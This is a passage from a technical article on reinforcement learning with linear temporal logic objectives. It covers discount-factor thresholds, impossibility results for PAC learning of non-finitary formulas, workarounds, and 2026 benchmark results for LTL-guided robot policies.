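| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.895 | safe road |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.989 | safe road |

The robot chooses correctly only if $\gamma^{10}>0.9$, so $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.9895. If the safe road took 101 steps, the threshold would be about 0.9989. If the short road failed only one time in a thousand, the threshold would be about 0.9999 even with an eleven-step safe road. The threshold depends on the lengths and risks of the roads, which the robot was supposed to learn. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives this dependence as one of two reasons why existing methods with optimality guarantees are impractical. The other is that they need too many samples, and a discount factor very close to 1 tends to slow learning further.

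Alur and colleagues consider a designer who knows the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities, and wants to translate an LTL formula into a reward machine with discounted rewards. For every possible set of probabilities, any policy that maximises the reward should also maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. The researchers show that no method can do this for all LTL formulas if the environment stays unchanged. In the example with two roads, any fixed $\gamma$ below 1 fails once the short road is safe enough.

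### What no learner can guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a basic limit remains even if the robot learns without rewards. They use a standard requirement called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner must find a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples must be at most polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of states and the number of actions, and the same bound must hold for every environment.

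They prove that a learner of this kind exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number $H$ such that the first $H$ steps of any run settle whether the formula holds. The delivery deadline c ∨ ○c ∨ ○○c is finitary, but the plain goal ◇c and □¬lab are not. Although ◇c is co-safe, a robot that has not arrived after a million steps may still arrive later.

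The main example in the proof is easy to picture with two unmarked buttons. At each press, one of them opens the door to the customer with a small probability $p$, and the other opens a trapdoor with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. A robot that knows the right button can press it until the door opens and so satisfy ◇c with probability 1. But if nothing has happened in $N$ practice presses, the robot can only guess, and it will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two ways the buttons may be wired. The chance that nothing happens is at least $(1-p)^N$, so the requirement implies

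$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}\quad\text{for }\delta<\tfrac12 .$$

For $\delta=0.1$, the robot needs at least 1,609 presses if $p$ is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since it doesn't know $p$, no number of presses guarantees a good policy. The environment has three states and two actions whatever $p$ is, so a bound on the presses needed can't be based on those numbers alone.

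Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary by finding a run whose verdict can change after any number of repetitions. A robot that rests forever violates ◇c, but one that visits the customer after any number of rests satisfies it. Similarly, a robot can stay out of the laboratory for any length of time and then violate □¬lab by entering. The labels on these runs make the two-button environment a hard case for the corresponding formula. The result holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state at will, which real robots can't do.

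Alur and colleagues independently reached a similar result for safety goals such as □¬lab and reachability goals such as ◇c. Their learner keeps updating its policy, and they count how often the current policy is more than $\epsilon$ below the best. They show that no algorithm can keep this count below a limit that depends only on the size of the problem and the desired accuracy, even if the limit grows faster than any polynomial. Under both results, the designer cannot fix in advance a number of samples after which it is safe to stop, though a learner may still eventually find the best policy.

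Finitary formulas avoid this problem because very rare events hardly matter within a fixed number of steps. If a transition has probability one in a million, the chance that it occurs within 100 steps is at most 0.0001, so a robot that has never seen it loses almost nothing by ignoring it. Over an unlimited number of steps, the same transition can determine whether the robot satisfies the formula.

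Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on the three-state environment, using up to 100,000 samples and values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001. As $p$ fell, the algorithms needed more samples to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time.

### Ways round the limit

A designer can make the formula finitary by setting a deadline. Plain LTL is clumsy for this, because "stay in the room for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms, but some specification languages express such limits briefly. The deadline must still be long enough for the real task. With a limit of ten steps, the robot in the two-road example would again choose the short road.

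Knowledge about the environment can also help. If the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, the two-button example no longer applies, and Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm that gives a PAC guarantee under such an assumption. The assumption may be reasonable for machines with known failure rates, but it is hard to justify for a street, where the event that matters may be one nobody has recorded.

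Other algorithms run for a fixed time and report how far their policy could be from the best one. The report may be useless, since the only bound they can correctly give is sometimes the full 100 percentage points.

The remaining option is to change the objective, for example to discounted rewards or to the geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues, whose operators expire at random. Efficient PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but their guarantee covers the discounted total, so a robot with $\gamma=0.95$ could learn the short road perfectly. Alur and colleagues show that no reduction from safety or reachability goals to discounted rewards ensures that every nearly optimal policy for the rewards is also nearly optimal for the goal. This holds even if the reduction may modify the environment. If such a reduction existed, it would give a PAC guarantee for formulas where none is possible.

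### Results from 2026

Recent experiments use neural networks and simulated robots, and judge the policies by tests instead of proofs. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trained robot can follow formulas it was not trained on. The benchmark has 19 environment variants. In the basic ones, the robot has to reach and avoid letters on a grid, coloured zones on a floor, or coloured regions around a robot arm. The table gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the formula, first for the kind of formula used in training and then for new kinds.

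| Method | What guides the robot | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the rest of the formula | 59 → 1 | 58 → 4 | 37 → 0 |
| GCRL-LTL | subgoals from a search of the automaton | 76 → 66 | 85 → 63 | 90 → 82 |
| RAD-Embeddings | a numerical summary of the automaton | 91 → 79 | 92 → 69 | 96 → 75 |
| DeepLTL | a sequence of subgoals | 83 → 70 | 84 → 71 | 98 → 95 |
| GenZ-LTL | only the current subgoal | 98 → 94 | 98 → 96 | 100 → 100 |

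LTL2Action's performance collapses on new formulas, while GenZ-LTL's drops by at most four points, probably because a long, unfamiliar formula still breaks down into familiar subgoals such as "reach blue, avoid green". The same group created GenZ-LTL and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Endless tasks were harder. When the robot had to keep visiting several letters while avoiding others, GCRL-LTL broke the safety rule in 56% of runs, DeepLTL in 37% and GenZ-LTL in 3%. Guo and colleagues report violations and the number of visits to accepting states for these tasks, because a test of limited length can't show that a robot would continue forever.

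They also ran policies trained for a single robot on several robots at once. On tasks that required the robots to be in the same zone at the same time, the success rates were 44% for GCRL-LTL, 51% for DeepLTL and 69% for GenZ-LTL. A central program divided the formula among the robots, but the robots could not communicate, so none could wait for another to finish its part. Collisions did not count.

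In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) do without the automaton, which may be too large to build. One neural network, the predictor, reads the whole history and estimates the probability that the robot will later satisfy the specification. A second network, the actor, chooses actions from the current state and the predictor's internal features, which are meant to replace the automaton state.

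The theory behind this assumes that, in the same place, different automaton states lead to clearly different chances of success. This can fail both early and late in training. A robot that never succeeds has a chance of 0 in every automaton state. A perfect courier with unlimited time will succeed from the rest area with or without the parcel, so its chance is 1 in both cases. In the experiments, however, a simple classifier recovered the true automaton state from the features more than 99% of the time for a simulated four-legged robot and 94% of the time on a grid.

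The four-legged robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, go to a yellow one after any visit to an orange one, and avoid a red landmark and a second robot. Brozovich and colleagues measured average reward instead of success rates. Their method averaged 0.091, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that were given the automaton, but it learned more slowly.

On the grid, the robot had to do one errand $n$ times and then another exactly $n$ times, with $n$ as large as possible. No finite automaton can check this for every $n$, because it would have to count without limit. Four of five training runs reached $n=9$, and the fifth stayed at $n=1$. A competing method, using a 137-state automaton that could count to 15, reached $n=2$.

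Olivieri and colleagues keep the automaton and enrich the basic statements of the formula. In ordinary LTL, "at A" is a label that some separate piece of software sets. In their version, a designer can write the condition into the formula as arithmetic. For a car that must reach A and then B without leaving a permitted strip, the formula is

$$\Box(x_{\min}\le x\le x_{\max})\ \wedge\ \Diamond\big((x-x_a)^2+(y-y_a)^2<r_a^2\ \wedge\ \Diamond\,((x-x_b)^2+(y-y_b)^2<r_b^2)\big).$$

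At each step, a general-purpose solver determines which of these conditions hold, and an ordinary automaton uses the results to track progress through the formula. A reader can check the definition of "at A" directly, though if the radius is badly chosen, a car that drives past A would still count as being there.

The numbers in the formula also make it possible to use hindsight experience replay (HER), which treats the point the car reached in a failed attempt as if it had been the goal, so the attempt becomes a successful example for a different target. Olivieri and colleagues compared plain training, CRM, HER and the combination of CRM and HER on four parking tasks, with 20 training runs each. Plain training never found a successful policy on the more complex tasks. The combination was the best method or close to it on every task, and it was the only method that learned to succeed on one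 of the hardest.
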